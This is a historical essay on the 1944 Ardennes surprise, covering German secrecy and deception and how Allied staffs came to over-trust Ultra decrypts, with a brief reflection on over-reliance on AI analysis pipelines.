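# The 1944 Ardennes surprise, Allied reliance on Ultra decrypts, and what it implies for trusting AI analysis

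## The attack of 16 December 1944 and the intelligence the Allies had

The Battle of the Bulge, or Ardennes counteroffensive, began before dawn on 16 December 1944, when three German armies attacked a thinly held part of the American line in Belgium and Luxembourg. The attack, the larger of Germany's last two offensives in the west, surprised Allied commanders even though their codebreakers had been reading secret German radio messages for years. *The Ardennes* (1965), Hugh Cole's official US Army history of the battle, ranked the episode close to Pearl Harbor for the amount of polemic and self-justification it had drawn.

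### The front and the German plan

By December the Allies held a line from the North Sea to Switzerland and were attacking along much of it. They had taken heavy losses in their November offensives and had not crossed the Rhine. On 7 December General Dwight D. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, and his senior commanders met at Maastricht and agreed on an all-out offensive early in the new year. Eisenhower meant to keep up the pressure until then, and he gave the US Third Army permission to attack on the Saar on 19 December.

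The Allies sent troops to the areas where they planned to attack, near the Roer river in the north, on the way to the Ruhr industrial region, and near the Saar in the south. The Ardennes lay between them, a region of parallel ridges, deep valleys and forest with few good roads. The German attacking force assembled in the Eifel, the part of the same upland that lies across the border in Germany.

Most of the Ardennes front belonged to the US VIII Corps under Major General Troy Middleton. Cole puts its length at about 85 miles, held by three infantry divisions, which is roughly three times the frontage that American doctrine gave a force of that size. The corps had 68,822 men. Two of the divisions, the 4th and the 28th, had suffered some 9,000 battle casualties between them in the Hürtgen Forest and were absorbing replacements. The third, the 106th, had just arrived from the United States and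 finished taking over its positions on 12 December. (Other lengths appear in print because writers measure different stretches. Cole himself gives 104 miles, and about 83,000 men, for everything in the path of the attack, which takes in another new division just to the north.)

Soldiers called the sector a "ghost front", according to Roger Cirillo's *Ardennes-Alsace*, a US Army campaign history, and one company commander described it as a nursery and old folks' home. The generals knew it was thinly held. Eisenhower had spoken of the danger of a "nasty little Kasserine", a reference to the American defeat in Tunisia in 1943, but he left the troops where they were. Lieutenant General Omar Bradley, whose army group held the sector, called it a calculated risk. In Cole's view, the risk was no more precisely calculated than the one any commander takes when thinning one part of a front to attack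 from another.

Hitler had been planning to attack since September. Forrest Pogue recounts in *The Winter Counteroffensives* (1954), a chapter of the Army's official volume on Eisenhower's command, that Hitler ordered the formation of a new armoured force, the Sixth Panzer Army, on 13 September with a counteroffensive in mind. Field Marshals Gerd von Rundstedt and Walter Model, who would have to carry out the plan, received a formal description of it only on 1 November.

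The German plan was to break through the Ardennes, seize crossings over the river Meuse, then turn north-west and drive about 60 miles further to the port of Antwerp. Success would cut the Allied supply lines in the north and trap about a third of the Allied ground forces. Hitler believed it might even break up the Anglo-American coalition and free him to deal with the Russians. Rundstedt and Model thought the army too weak for this and proposed a smaller pincer movement around Aachen, but Hitler refused. He did agree to delay the attack from November to the middle of December, because the troops and supplies were not ready. He also wanted bad weather, because Allied aircraft controlled the sky by day.

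The Sixth Panzer Army had the main role, in the north. The Fifth Panzer Army was to strike to its south, and the weaker Seventh Army was to guard the southern flank. Cole counts over 200,000 German combat troops in the forward assembly area, with about 500 medium tanks and 1,900 guns and rocket launchers. They attacked on a 60-mile front. German infantry outnumbered American infantry by about three to one overall and by six to one where the Germans had massed.

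### The surprise and the outcome

On 15 December VIII Corps wrote in its daily situation report that there was nothing to report. The next morning at 9.15, with the attack already under way, Bradley's staff held its usual briefing. The operations officer announced no change on the VIII Corps front. The intelligence officer added that a German division moving north might explain the many vehicles troops had noticed in part of the sector. According to Pogue, Bradley's headquarters had still not heard of the attack more than four hours after the first assault.

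Bradley was with Eisenhower at Supreme Headquarters when news of the attack arrived that afternoon. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, reminded Bradley that he had been wishing for a counterattack, and Bradley answered that he had not wanted one this big. Eisenhower and Bradley at once ordered one armoured division towards the sector from each side, but for two days the Allies still thought the Germans might only be trying to draw troops away from planned Allied offensives.

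Some officers said afterwards that they had seen the attack coming. Pogue had to judge those claims without minutes, because staffs kept few records of what intelligence officers told their commanders in person. He therefore looked at whether a warning had led the commander to move any troops. Pogue admits that this test is crude, since a commander can ignore a good warning, but the evidence all suggests that commanders did not expect a major attack. On 13 December the First Army took part of the VIII Corps's armoured reserve and gave it to a neighbouring corps for an attack. Middleton had orders that month to fake the arrival of extra units, in the hope of drawing German divisions towards his front. On the 15th Field Marshal Sir Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the northern army group, asked Eisenhower whether he might go to England the following week. The First Army's intelligence chief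 was on leave in Paris when the Germans attacked.

The offensive still failed. American troops held the northern shoulder near Monschau and the Elsenborn ridge, delayed the Germans for days at St Vith, and kept the encircled road junction of Bastogne. The sky cleared on 23 December and Allied aircraft returned. The deepest German advance, about 60 miles, came on the tenth day and stopped short of the Meuse. The Allies counterattacked in strength on 3 January, and by 28 January 1945 they had regained all the lost ground. Published casualty totals differ. Cirillo counts only American losses in the Ardennes, with 41,315 in December and 39,672 in January, or about 81,000 in total. In February 1945 Eisenhower's headquarters estimated 76,890 Allied losses, including 1,408 British. Estimates of German losses run from 67,200 to about 103,000. Pogue later estimated that the battle had delayed the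 end of the war by four to six weeks, and considered it a serious inconvenience for the Allies rather than a catastrophe.

### The commanders and their intelligence chiefs

Eisenhower's headquarters was SHAEF, the Supreme Headquarters, Allied Expeditionary Force. The army groups were below it, followed by the armies, corps and divisions. Every American headquarters from division upwards had an intelligence section called G-2, and the officer who ran it was also called the G-2. Historians often use the term for British intelligence chiefs as well.

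| Headquarters | Commander | Intelligence chief |
|---|---|---|
| SHAEF | General Dwight D. Eisenhower | Major General Kenneth Strong (British) |
| 21st Army Group, in the north | Field Marshal Sir Bernard Montgomery | Brigadier Edgar Williams |
| 12th Army Group, in the centre | Lieutenant General Omar Bradley | Brigadier General Edwin Sibert |
| First Army, under Bradley | Lieutenant General Courtney Hodges | Colonel B. A. Dickson |
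| Third Army, under Bradley | Lieutenant General George Patton | Colonel Oscar Koch |

Bradley also had the Ninth Army, north of the First, and another army group under Lieutenant General Jacob Devers held Alsace. Middleton's VIII Corps answered to Hodges, so a warning from the Ardennes had to pass through Dickson's staff and then Sibert's before it reached SHAEF. Each staff condensed the reports it received from below. Bradley wrote after the war that he had commanded almost three quarters of a million men on a 230-mile front and could not even scan the estimates of subordinate units. He relied on Sibert and his army commanders to tell him what mattered, and he said none of them warned him about the Ardennes.

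The intelligence chiefs did not get on. Pogue interviewed several of them between 1946 and 1948, including Strong, Sibert and Dickson, and concluded that they had cooperated very little, as he recalled in *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk to an association of analysts at the US National Security Agency. Dickson had been Bradley's intelligence chief in North Africa and had hoped to follow him to the 12th Army Group. Bradley chose Sibert instead, and the two men became rivals, each insisting that his own information was better. Williams, an Oxford history don in peacetime, thought Strong was the least informed of all the intelligence chiefs. After the battle, both Sibert and Dickson claimed to have been right about the Ardennes. Historians also disagree about Koch's record. Carlo D'Este's *December 16, 1944* calls him the one exception to the general misreading of the German build-up, but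 Cirillo writes that both Koch and Dickson thought the build-up was preparation to counter their own armies' attacks.

### Ultra and the other sources

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from breaking high-grade German ciphers. Most of it came from Enigma, a family of machines that the German army, navy and air force used to scramble messages letter by letter through turning rotors. A smaller and often more valuable part came from Fish, the British codename for the enciphered teleprinter links between the German high command and its senior commanders. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England turned the intercepted signals back into readable messages, called decrypts. Late in the war they produced about 90,000 decrypts a month from Enigma and Fish together, and special liaison officers took the resulting intelligence to a small circle of people in the field.

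The Americans also had Magic, their name for intelligence from Japanese ciphers. It was relevant to Europe because Japan's ambassador in Berlin sent home long reports of his conversations with German leaders, including Hitler. The Allies also used traffic analysis, which means learning about an enemy from the volume, origin and pattern of radio signals without reading them. A burst of signals from a new place can reveal a headquarters even when the cipher is unbroken.

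Ultra and traffic analysis both depend on the enemy using radio. Orders sent by telephone line or courier leave no radio signal to intercept. Radio silence, an order not to transmit, therefore defeats both methods, though the Allies could still intercept a Japanese ambassador's messages to Tokyo when the German army was silent.

The Allies also had ordinary sources: prisoners and deserters, captured papers, patrols, agents, and aerial photographs and sightings. These had their own weaknesses that autumn. Local people in France and Belgium had told the Allies a great deal, but that help stopped on German soil. In the Ardennes, the Americans had too few men to send patrols far into German-held territory.

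### A secret kept until the 1970s

The British government did not allow anyone to write openly about Ultra until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the delivery of Ultra to commanders, published *The Ultra Secret*. The US Army's two main official accounts of the Ardennes surprise, by Cole and Pogue, were published before then. Cole's section on the intelligence failure in *The Ardennes* covers staff summaries, prisoners and air reconnaissance, but not decrypts. His preface refers readers to Pogue's volume for the work of Allied intelligence before the attack, but Pogue wrote there only that the Allies had lost "certain other types of intelligence" once they entered Germany.

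That wording was deliberate. Pogue explained in 1980 that he had suspected a secret source and had wrongly guessed that it was a spy network. Sibert, angry at a draft of the chapter, had asked about Pogue's security clearance, which was not high enough. Sibert said he would face a court martial for explaining, but if he could explain, Pogue would not hold him responsible, because his staff had stopped receiving information they used to have. Pogue was not persuaded. He told Smith that the generals had the other information and had not passed it to the commanders who needed it.

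By 1980, when Ultra was no longer secret, Pogue gave it a much larger role in his account. He said the intelligence staffs had grown so used to getting the answer from Ultra that they neglected careful study of other evidence, and that they explained away signs of a build-up by assuming Ultra would have revealed a coming attack. Bradley, too, later wrote that Ultra had become "virtually infallible" to his intelligence staff. Cirillo, by contrast, writes that Ultra did supply clues, though no definite statement of Hitler's intentions, and that the German plan's best protection was the Allies' own belief that Germany would not attack. If he is right, the staffs might have misread even a full set of decrypts.

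The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on an AI pipeline, in which software collects, filters and summarises information and AI models draw conclusions from it for a human user. Such a system can also be right so often that its users stop checking it and take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Did trust in Ultra cause the surprise of 16 December, and if it did, how far should anyone trust an AI analyst with an equally good record?

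## How decrypts reached commanders and earned their trust

German messages reached generals in the field only after several stages of processing, each of which could add something to a message or lose part of it. Before Bradley heard about a signal at his morning briefing, intercept operators had written it down, codebreakers had found its key, a team at Bletchley Park had translated and explained it, cipher clerks had radioed it out, and an American intelligence officer had worked out what it meant for his part of the front.

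### From a German transmitter to Hut 3

Suppose a German army headquarters ordered a division to move. A clerk enciphered the order on an Enigma machine, using a setting that changed daily, and a radio operator sent it in Morse code. An Allied operator then had to hear it. Deutsch notes in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* that this was hard because the Germans sent thousands of messages a day and many of the transmissions had only a short range. The Allied operator wrote down a string of meaningless letters, and if interference hid some, everyone who handled the message afterward had to work around the gap.

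Codebreakers next had to find the setting. Deutsch puts the number of variations at six sextillion for the version of Enigma with five rotors to choose from, and the codebreakers searched them with electromechanical machines called bombes. Settings found late were often worthless. In the first winter of the war, the codebreakers did not find the setting for a message of 26 October until 17 January. By 1944 they were reading the German air force's main cipher every day, but they still broke other ciphers late or not at all.

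The readable German text went to Hut 3, the Bletchley Park section for army and air force messages. *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain* (Van Doren, 2005) describes the section's work using the account of Ralph Bennett, a duty officer there. A bare translation was usually hard to understand, because one German officer was writing to another who already knew the background. Hut 3 therefore added a comment explaining what the sender and receiver would have had in mind. Its staff could consult a card index with hundreds of thousands of entries on German units, people and places. They also marked their own guesses. If interference had garbled a place name, an officer who suggested the likely one had to say whether the indications for it were slight, fair or strong.

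Hut 3 reported what the messages contained and left others to estimate what the enemy would do next. After the German surrender, the US Army reviewed its officers' experience with Ultra in a study now in the NSA's records, and only one of those officers objected to this division of labour. They had smaller complaints about unclear signals. A signal might give a map reference without showing whether it came from the German text or from an adviser's informed guess. One British adviser wrote that a depot "disposed of" a quantity of fuel, meaning that it had the fuel on hand, and some of the Americans misunderstood.

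Hut 3 also chose what to send, and it sent only a small part of what the codebreakers read. It sent more than 11,000 signals to commands in the field between 1 October 1944 and 31 January 1945, according to Bennett's count, or about 2,750 a month. Bletchley Park was producing roughly 90,000 decrypts a month at the time. The ratio of one to 33 is only a rough guide, since the decrypts included naval messages and a single signal could draw on several of them. About half the signals concerned the western front, or 40 to 50 a day. A staff receiving that many signals would not have felt short of information, even if none of it came from one particular stretch of the line.

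### From Hut 3 to the general

Special Liaison Units, most of them British, received the signals in the field and deciphered them. Army groups generally had a British cipher machine called Typex, but armies had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key that clerks used once and then destroyed. The pads were more secure but much slower. According to the NSA study, the same number of clerks could handle at least three times as many messages with a machine. Bad weather also garbled more of the pad messages, and clerks found them harder to repair. The rule that armies use pads dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun an army headquarters. One liaison officer complained that it gave the slowest system to the headquarters that most needed speed.

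Armies also received a narrower selection of decrypts than army groups. Hut 3 held back from them much of the material on other fronts and wider strategy, so they depended on informal summaries from their army group for the rest. Hodges's staff at First Army therefore learned less about the German high command's affairs than Bradley's staff did, and learned it later.

At each American headquarters, an Ultra officer took over the signals from the cipher clerks. In March 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, had directed these officers to evaluate the signals, present them in usable form, help combine them with other intelligence, and stop anyone from using them in a way that gave away the secret. Some 28 men did this job in Europe. Only two were regular soldiers, and by far the largest group were lawyers. Most worked alone, seven days a week, in a guarded tent or van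 with a safe and some folding maps. They used no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the entries in their records, but they kept full records because they needed the background as soon as a new signal came in and could not tell in advance which entries would matter.

The general usually heard the result at a daily briefing of 15 to 30 minutes, which covered the main news of the past 24 hours and occasionally included a special study. The Ultra officer added local knowledge that Hut 3 did not have, and he could compare a signal with evidence from that day's prisoners and photographs. The briefing left out most of the detail and probably some of the uncertainty, though the study does not discuss the uncertainty. A briefing on the past 24 hours is also better suited to reporting sudden changes than a three-month build-up.

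### How Ultra earned its reputation

*American Signal Intelligence in Northwest Africa and Western Europe* (Howe, 2010) reprints British security rules from March 1943, which the US War Department approved in June. Under these rules, recipients could regard Ultra as reliable and act on it, as long as they protected the source. The rules alone seem to have convinced few of them. Major Warrack Wallace, whom Bletchley Park sent to observe Patton's Third Army in the late summer of 1944, found that an intelligent person needed time to accept that Ultra was reliable, because it first seemed "too good to be true" (quoted in Shwedo, 2000, *XIX Tactical Air Command and Ultra*).

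Early in 1941 Ultra showed the British that General Erwin Rommel, the new German commander in North Africa, had orders to wait until May before attacking. He attacked in March. The codebreakers had read the orders correctly and Rommel had disobeyed them, but for a time the British had to wonder whether the Germans had discovered Ultra and were using it to deceive them. Later successes did much to restore their confidence. Deutsch writes that Rommel's detailed plan for the 1943 battle of Medenine, in Tunisia, reached Montgomery the evening before the battle, at about the same time as it reached Rommel's own superior in Italy.

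The German counter-attack towards Avranches in August 1944 was the important case for the Americans in France, above all for Patton's Third Army. The Allies had just broken out of Normandy, and supplies reached Patton's army through a narrow corridor near Avranches. Early on 7 August, parts of four German armoured divisions attacked near Mortain, about 30 kilometres from the town, to reach the coast and cut him off. Ultra had reported the concentration of these forces during the first week of August, according to Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019). On 9 August, when the attack seemed to have failed, Ultra also revealed Hitler's order to continue, although his troops were in danger of encirclement.

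Until the Avranches attack, the Third Army's Ultra officer, Lieutenant Colonel Melvin Helfers, had given his material to Koch, the intelligence chief, and Patton did not know that Helfers was there. When Patton met Helfers, he asked why nobody had told him. Koch explained that after their bad experience with British liaison troops in Africa and Sicily, he had thought it best not to mention them. Van Doren identifies the attack as the turning point. The Third Army then set up a special Ultra briefing every morning, which Patton attended regularly. Wallace wrote in September that a single message, like the one at Avranches, might save a whole campaign.

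Some historians say that Ultra revealed the time of the attack at Mortain and allowed Bradley to strengthen the positions in its path, while others call this a myth. Either way, the Third Army's staff believed that Ultra had detected a large German armoured attack in preparation, which they would need it to do again in December. But Hitler had sent his order of 9 August by radio because he no longer trusted the telephone and teleprinter lines after the attempt on his life on 20 July. Mortain was therefore weak evidence that Ultra would detect an attack that German staffs arranged by wire on their own soil.

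Other headquarters came to trust Ultra through smaller cases. When the US Ninth Army took over the siege of Brest, its Ultra officer told the staff that their estimates of the German garrison were 50 per cent too low, and a count of prisoners proved him right within a week. In the Colmar pocket in Alsace, agents kept reporting large German forces. Decrypts contradicted these reports, and the US Seventh Army avoided committing troops unnecessarily.

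Some of the successes depended on the absence of an Ultra report. Two days after the Allied landing in southern France in August 1944, the commander of the Seventh Army had to decide whether to chase the retreating Germans and leave his right flank exposed to an attack from the Alps. The decrypts gave no sign that the Germans there would do anything but defend. He went ahead with the pursuit, and the German Nineteenth Army escaped only by abandoning its heavy equipment. On a smaller scale, the Third Army's ordinary intelligence staff twice reported German divisions on its front that the last Ultra report had placed in Italy. The Ultra briefing noted that no message had shown them leaving. The divisions were still in Italy, and prisoners who had strayed to France from them had misled the staff.

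Those inferences were reasonable, because German divisions on the move usually produced radio traffic. They also gave staffs practice in treating a lack of Ultra reports as evidence, which they trusted more each time they proved right. By the winter some commanders would act on Ultra when other evidence had not persuaded them. Many sources pointed to a German air attack at New Year 1945, but the commander of one American tactical air force wanted to keep all his aircraft on the offensive. He agreed to dawn patrols over his own airfields only after his staff showed him the Ultra evidence. The patrols were in the air when German fighters arrived on 1 January.

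### Three headquarters

The NSA study describes Ultra as "the guide and the censor" to conclusions from other intelligence, and considers this role more important than its use as a separate source. The American headquarters disagreed about how closely to follow Ultra's guidance. They differed most clearly over the order of battle, the staff's record of enemy units, their strength and their positions.

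Bradley's 12th Army Group used Ultra most widely. Lieutenant Colonels Charles Murnane and Samuel Orr ran an office under the harmless name of the Estimates and Appreciations Group. At 9.45 each morning, after the ordinary staff briefing, they presented the last day's Ultra to Bradley, his senior staff and the commander of the Ninth Air Force. The head of intelligence then discussed what the enemy might do, and Bradley gave his own view and asked for comments. At 11.30 a larger group of specialists, including the chief of the order-of-battle section, went over the same signals less formally. Because he saw Ultra, the chief could steer the interpretation of prisoners' statements and other open sources, and keep reports that Ultra contradicted out of the intelligence summaries.

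This must have removed many errors. The staff would no longer go looking for a division that a prisoner had wrongly named. But if Ultra was out of date on some point, the same practice could remove the report that would have corrected it, and readers of the summaries could not see that this had happened. An officer who found that the summary agreed with Ultra might also think he had two independent sources, when Ultra had already shaped the summary.

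Koch did the reverse at Third Army. He barred his order-of-battle officer from Ultra, so the section had to build its record from prisoners, captured papers and other open sources. Koch then compared that record with Ultra himself. Others urged him to give the section access to Ultra and avoid duplicated work. In an example Shwedo gives, the section announced one morning that it had identified five German divisions opposite Third Army, all of which were already on Helfers's Ultra map. Two had been there for a week, two for three days and one since the day before. Koch still refused. He also used the open-source record as cover, since an order that appeared to rest on prisoners' statements would not give Ultra away.

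Writers differ on how much Patton relied on Ultra. Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, maintains that he never relied on it heavily, whereas Shwedo argues that it lay behind many of the apparent gambles in his drive across France. Zabecki's view is hard to reconcile with several accounts that Patton paid close attention to the daily briefings. Koch's system gave Patton a second picture of the enemy that he would still have if the decrypts stopped. It did not lower anyone's opinion of Ultra. In the comparisons that Wallace recorded, Ultra was either earlier than the open sources or right where they were wrong.

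First Army made less use of Ultra than either of them. At first Dickson, its intelligence chief, took the signals to Hodges and his chief of staff twice a day himself, unsorted and without comment. Later he let the Ultra officer, Lieutenant Colonel Adolph Rosengarten, see them after everyone else. Rosengarten kept records and plotted a map to show Dickson that the staff was overlooking valuable information, and Dickson gradually let him sort and edit the material. Dickson did not accept a written summary until early December. It came twice a day and explained whether the situation had changed and why. Even then Dickson read it to Hodges, and Rosengarten never briefed the general directly.

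*German Deception in the Ardennes* (Deming, 1989) quotes Rosengarten's complaint that other readers, for want of anything better to do, would seize on an important-looking signal and rush it to Dickson before anyone had studied it. Hut 3 had designed its signals for staffs that would compare them with earlier ones, and for months Hodges heard them without that comparison. Rosengarten's account is the main evidence here, and he plainly found Dickson difficult. But Dickson also gave him ordinary intelligence work, which kept him in touch with other sources and gave him an advantage over the other Ultra officers. Rosengarten judged that Ultra had mostly settled questions about the enemy, but only when combined with other evidence.

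### What Ultra could not carry

Decrypts could reveal only what the Germans sent by radio, no matter how good the codebreaking was or how well a headquarters used the results. They did not cover orders sent by land line or courier. A plan that Hitler discussed in person with a few officers might produce no messages until the troops had to move, and radio silence, such as German commanders imposed that autumn, could hide much of the movement as well.

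Allied coverage of what the Germans did transmit also had gaps. A US report of May 1945, which Shwedo cites, warned that the codebreakers might read the order for an operation and miss the later message that changed or cancelled it. Staffs could not easily tell how large such gaps were, because they could not distinguish a missed message from one that was never sent. In his talk *Ardennes Campaign*, Pogue contrasted the Ardennes with the attack that the Germans launched near Colmar two weeks later, when some Ultra was available and the commanders were better prepared.

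In the NSA study, one of the Ultra officers warned that a staff could very easily lose touch with other sources and, just as easily, out of inertia, let Ultra replace the work of analysing them. He was writing after the war in Europe had ended, so the Ardennes may have influenced his warning. The warning does not show whether staffs had made that mistake by December 1944.

### What the corps did not hear

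Below army level, commanders and their staffs did not officially know that Ultra existed, and the British rules of 1943 prohibited passing it to them as such. An army commander who wanted a corps to act on Ultra had to put the information into an ordinary order, which could never contain the exact time, date or place of a German operation known from Ultra. The Allies feared that the enemy might capture or intercept the order and work out the source. If the Germans then changed their ciphers, Allied forces on every front would suffer.

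First Army applied this strictly. Deming, citing Rosengarten, reports that its corps received no information from Ultra unless another source had confirmed it. Suppose a decrypt placed a new panzer division in the Eifel. Dickson's staff could tell the corps about it if a prisoner or a patrol also identified the division, since the corps would then assume that the news came from that source. Otherwise, the staff had to keep it to themselves. Other armies found ways to pass on somewhat more. One Ultra officer wrote notes for lower headquarters that reviewed the enemy situation from open sources and included pieces of Ultra presented as speculation.

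Ultra officers could easily strike a false report from a summary before it went down to a corps, and nobody there would know that anything was missing. Adding a true report was much harder because it required a second source, which was often lacking in the thinly patrolled Ardennes.

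## How the Germans silenced one sector and advertised another

German commanders in the First World War had often hidden a coming offensive by attacking elsewhere first. In late 1944, as Cole explains, the Germans had neither the divisions nor the supplies for such diversions, and the Allies could move troops into the Ardennes quickly if they learned of the preparations. Hitler therefore confined the plan to a small group, hid troops in the Eifel, and let the Allies see other troops near Cologne while spreading a false story about their purpose.

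### Who knew

Hitler personally named the officers who could know about the offensive. At Rundstedt's headquarters and at Model's, which was subordinate to it, he at first included only the commander, the chief of staff, the operations officer, the quartermaster and one aide. Rundstedt's group left the offensive out of the headquarters' regular war diary, although that was also secret, and kept a separate diary without a secretary. Military and Gestapo agents watched the liaison officers who travelled between the headquarters with information. Other agents monitored the telephone and teleprinter lines day and night, and the officers knew it. Everyone in the group swore an oath of secrecy, often several, and signed at least one statement accepting the death penalty for a breach.

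Some of these rules dated from 1940. That January, a German aircraft carrying two liaison officers with the plan for the attack in the west made a forced landing in Belgium. Hitler then dictated a set of security rules. The first security order for the Ardennes restated them and barred liaison officers who knew the new plan from traveling by air.

The group had to grow around 10 November, when troops and supplies began to move in quantity. Hundreds of officers then had to help, but most could do so without knowing the purpose. Many senior commanders, as Pogue notes, knew little about their objectives or the forces involved until about a week before the attack. The troops found out the night before. Until the last hours, field commanders on the western front believed the high command was saving its reserves for defence, and they could not understand why it would not use them in the desperate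 fighting near Aachen and in Alsace. If the Allies had captured one of these commanders, he could have told them only the cover story, which he believed himself.

The Germans made mistakes too. Model's staff gave the armoured units code names, many of which hinted at the unit's number. The 9th Panzer Division became Neunkirchen (*neun* is German for nine), the 3rd Panzergrenadier Division became Drilling, or "triplet", and the 116th Panzer Division became Hundertmark, "hundred marks". An alert Allied analyst with the list could have identified many of the units.

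### An unchanged front in the Eifel

On 5 November General Alfred Jodl, operations chief of the German armed forces high command, issued detailed orders for deception and secrecy. He had only eight copies made. Deming reproduces a translation. Much of what Jodl required in the Eifel was meant to keep the Americans opposite from noticing any change.

He applied this to radio first. Rundstedt's headquarters had to keep the pattern of radio traffic unchanged while Model's army group moved into position, and arriving units had to keep radio silence. EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025) calls the blackout total, but Cole says the units already facing the Americans were exempt. That exemption was important because Allied operators would have noticed within days if every transmitter in the Eifel had stopped at once. Because the old stations kept transmitting and the new ones stayed silent, a traffic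 analyst would have kept hearing the same stations in the same places. Codebreakers might still have had messages to read, but only from divisions the Allies already knew about.

Jodl treated artillery the same way. Gunners in a new position normally register their guns by firing ranging shots to find the exact distance to their targets. In the Eifel only guns already in the line could do this, and they could fire only a few rounds a day. The total volume and type of fire had to stay the same. Newly arrived batteries did not fire at all before the attack. Their crews had to open the bombardment on 16 December without having registered, and the Germans accepted the loss of accuracy to preserve surprise.

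Prisoners could also have given the plan away. From 10 November Jodl stopped reconnaissance to keep the Americans from capturing anyone from a new unit, and German patrols went out mainly at night to look for American patrols. Officers whose divisions were not yet at the front could not join reconnaissance. Those who visited the area had to cover conspicuous uniforms, such as the black jackets of tank crews and the red trouser stripes of the general staff. Commanders removed from forward units the men they thought most likely to desert, mainly ethnic Germans from Alsace, Transylvania and other places outside Germany's old borders. Hitler demanded a daily list of deserters. Only five men deserted on the whole western front in the first twelve days of December.

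The troops hid in forests and small villages that did not look important enough to photograph, and they moved into the villages at night. According to EUCMH, not even a single soldier was allowed to walk in the street by day, and nobody was allowed to light a cooking fire. Security detachments patrolled the area looking for oversized vehicle parks, and they could dismiss a commander on the spot.

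Between 9 September and 15 December, about 1,500 troop trains and 500 supply trains reached this part of the front. Within 150 to 200 miles of the fighting, trains ran only in darkness or in weather that kept Allied reconnaissance aircraft away. The railway linked even small stations to the German weather service so that they could take advantage of any local change in the weather. Where possible, a train went from the Rhine to its unloading point and back in one night.

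Most of the attacking divisions stayed at least twelve miles behind the front until Hitler ordered the final assembly. They moved up over three nights, from 13 to 15 December. Gunners wrapped their gun wheels in straw and used horses to pull the guns forward, as German gunners had done in March 1918. On the second night German aircraft flew low over the American listening posts to drown out the noise of the engines.

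### A visible army near Cologne

The Germans did almost the opposite further north, around Rheydt, Jülich and Cologne, behind the front where the US First and Ninth Armies were attacking. From about mid-November they moved some troops and unloaded some trains in daylight. They repaired roads and evacuated civilians with little attempt at camouflage. They brought in more anti-aircraft guns with extra ammunition, so that Allied aircrews would notice the heavier fire.

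This activity supported a cover story, the Defensive Battle in the West. In this story, Germany expected the Americans to break through towards the Rhine between Cologne and Bonn, and was assembling a strong force north-west of Cologne to counter-attack. The Germans spread the story among their own commands and passed it to the Allies through neutrals and double agents. Even the offensive's code name, *Wacht am Rhein* ("Watch on the Rhine"), suggested defence, because it came from a patriotic song about guarding the river against the French.

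The Germans drew the most attention to the Sixth Panzer Army. Its headquarters appeared to stay north-west of Cologne, and four of its armoured divisions assembled in the same area. On 20 November the Germans added a fictitious Twenty-Fifth Army, supposedly ten divisions strong. Some of these were real panzer divisions that belonged to the Sixth Panzer Army. Jodl had asked for discreet radio signs of an army of eight to ten divisions in the area. A few lapses by an otherwise careful army were more believable than open broadcasts of its position.

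Cole writes that radio traffic in the north rose in step with the number of troops. But General Albert Praun, who headed the German army's signals service from 1944, recalled that both the Fifth and Sixth Panzer Armies kept radio silence before the attack (Praun, in *German Radio Intelligence*). Both could be right if the real divisions were silent and other transmitters imitated an army. This is plausible because Jodl's order gave Rundstedt's headquarters separate responsibility for radio deception, but neither writer describes how the operators carried out the deception.

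Jodl told Rundstedt's headquarters to keep units marching about over a wide area in the north so that it would still look full of troops after the assault troops had left for the Eifel.

### Why a half-truth worked

An intelligence staff can check a story about enemy troops against photographs, prisoners' statements and radio bearings, and a completely invented force might fail that check. Most of what the Allies could check near Cologne was true, because the new panzer army did exist and its tanks were there. The Germans lied about when and where it would attack, which photographs could not show.

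The cover story also explained whatever the Allies might notice in the Eifel. Jodl's order described a second counter-attack group there, which would strike the southern side of an American breakthrough. In Cole's version, the Germans played this group down as a small collection of worn-out divisions. An Allied officer who found an unexpected division in the Eifel could therefore fit it into the story without changing his estimate. Road repairs were harder to hide, so the Germans made them in both areas and gave the same explanation.

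The short distance between the two areas also helped the Germans. In early December the Sixth Panzer Army's tanks were spread from west of Cologne to south-west of Bonn, close enough to reach either front. In the last two nights of the assembly, no panzer division had to travel more than 50 miles. The Allies had little time to notice that the army had moved, and on 15 December the 12th Army Group's situation map still showed it at Cologne.

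It is harder to say how much the cover story itself misled the Allies. Deming says there is overwhelming evidence that the Germans deceived them, while Cole thinks nobody can determine how much the cover story influenced them. The Allies were making their main effort in the north, so they would have expected German reserves to go there anyway. Rundstedt's reputation for caution also gave them reason to expect a defensive plan.

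The 10 December estimate by Dickson, the First Army's intelligence chief, supports parts of both views. He expected the main German counter-attack after the Americans had crossed the Roer, which was close to what Hitler wanted him to believe. But he reviewed five German armies by name without including the invented Twenty-Fifth, which seems to have made little impression on the staff whose front the Germans were about to attack. Rosengarten, who handled Ultra for Dickson, wrote after the war that the enemy had had no cover plan, although he called German counter-intelligence superb. The surprise is strong evidence that the secrecy worked but weaker evidence that the cover story did, because the Allies might have believed much the same thing without it.

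### Did the Germans know that Enigma was broken?

Historians generally say the Germans did not know that Enigma had been broken. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that German investigators looked into the question many times during the war and concluded each time that Enigma was secure. They blamed leaks on other causes, including their own radio operators. Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's signals intelligence service, still defended Enigma in a book he published in 1970. He argued, among other things, that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph, but they had done so for 25 years.

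German records contain more doubt about Enigma's security than Bonatz admitted. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article for US National Security Agency staff, collects the warnings that German officials received. In 1939 they found decrypts showing that Polish codebreakers had read Enigma before the war. In 1943 an agent in Washington reported that the US Navy was reading orders to German submarines. In 1944 a German lieutenant named Frowein showed that a codebreaker could recover an Enigma setting if he could guess 50 letters of a message. The head of air force signals had already called the machine only 50 per cent secure in late 1942 and banned operational orders by radio. Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans were acting as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma.

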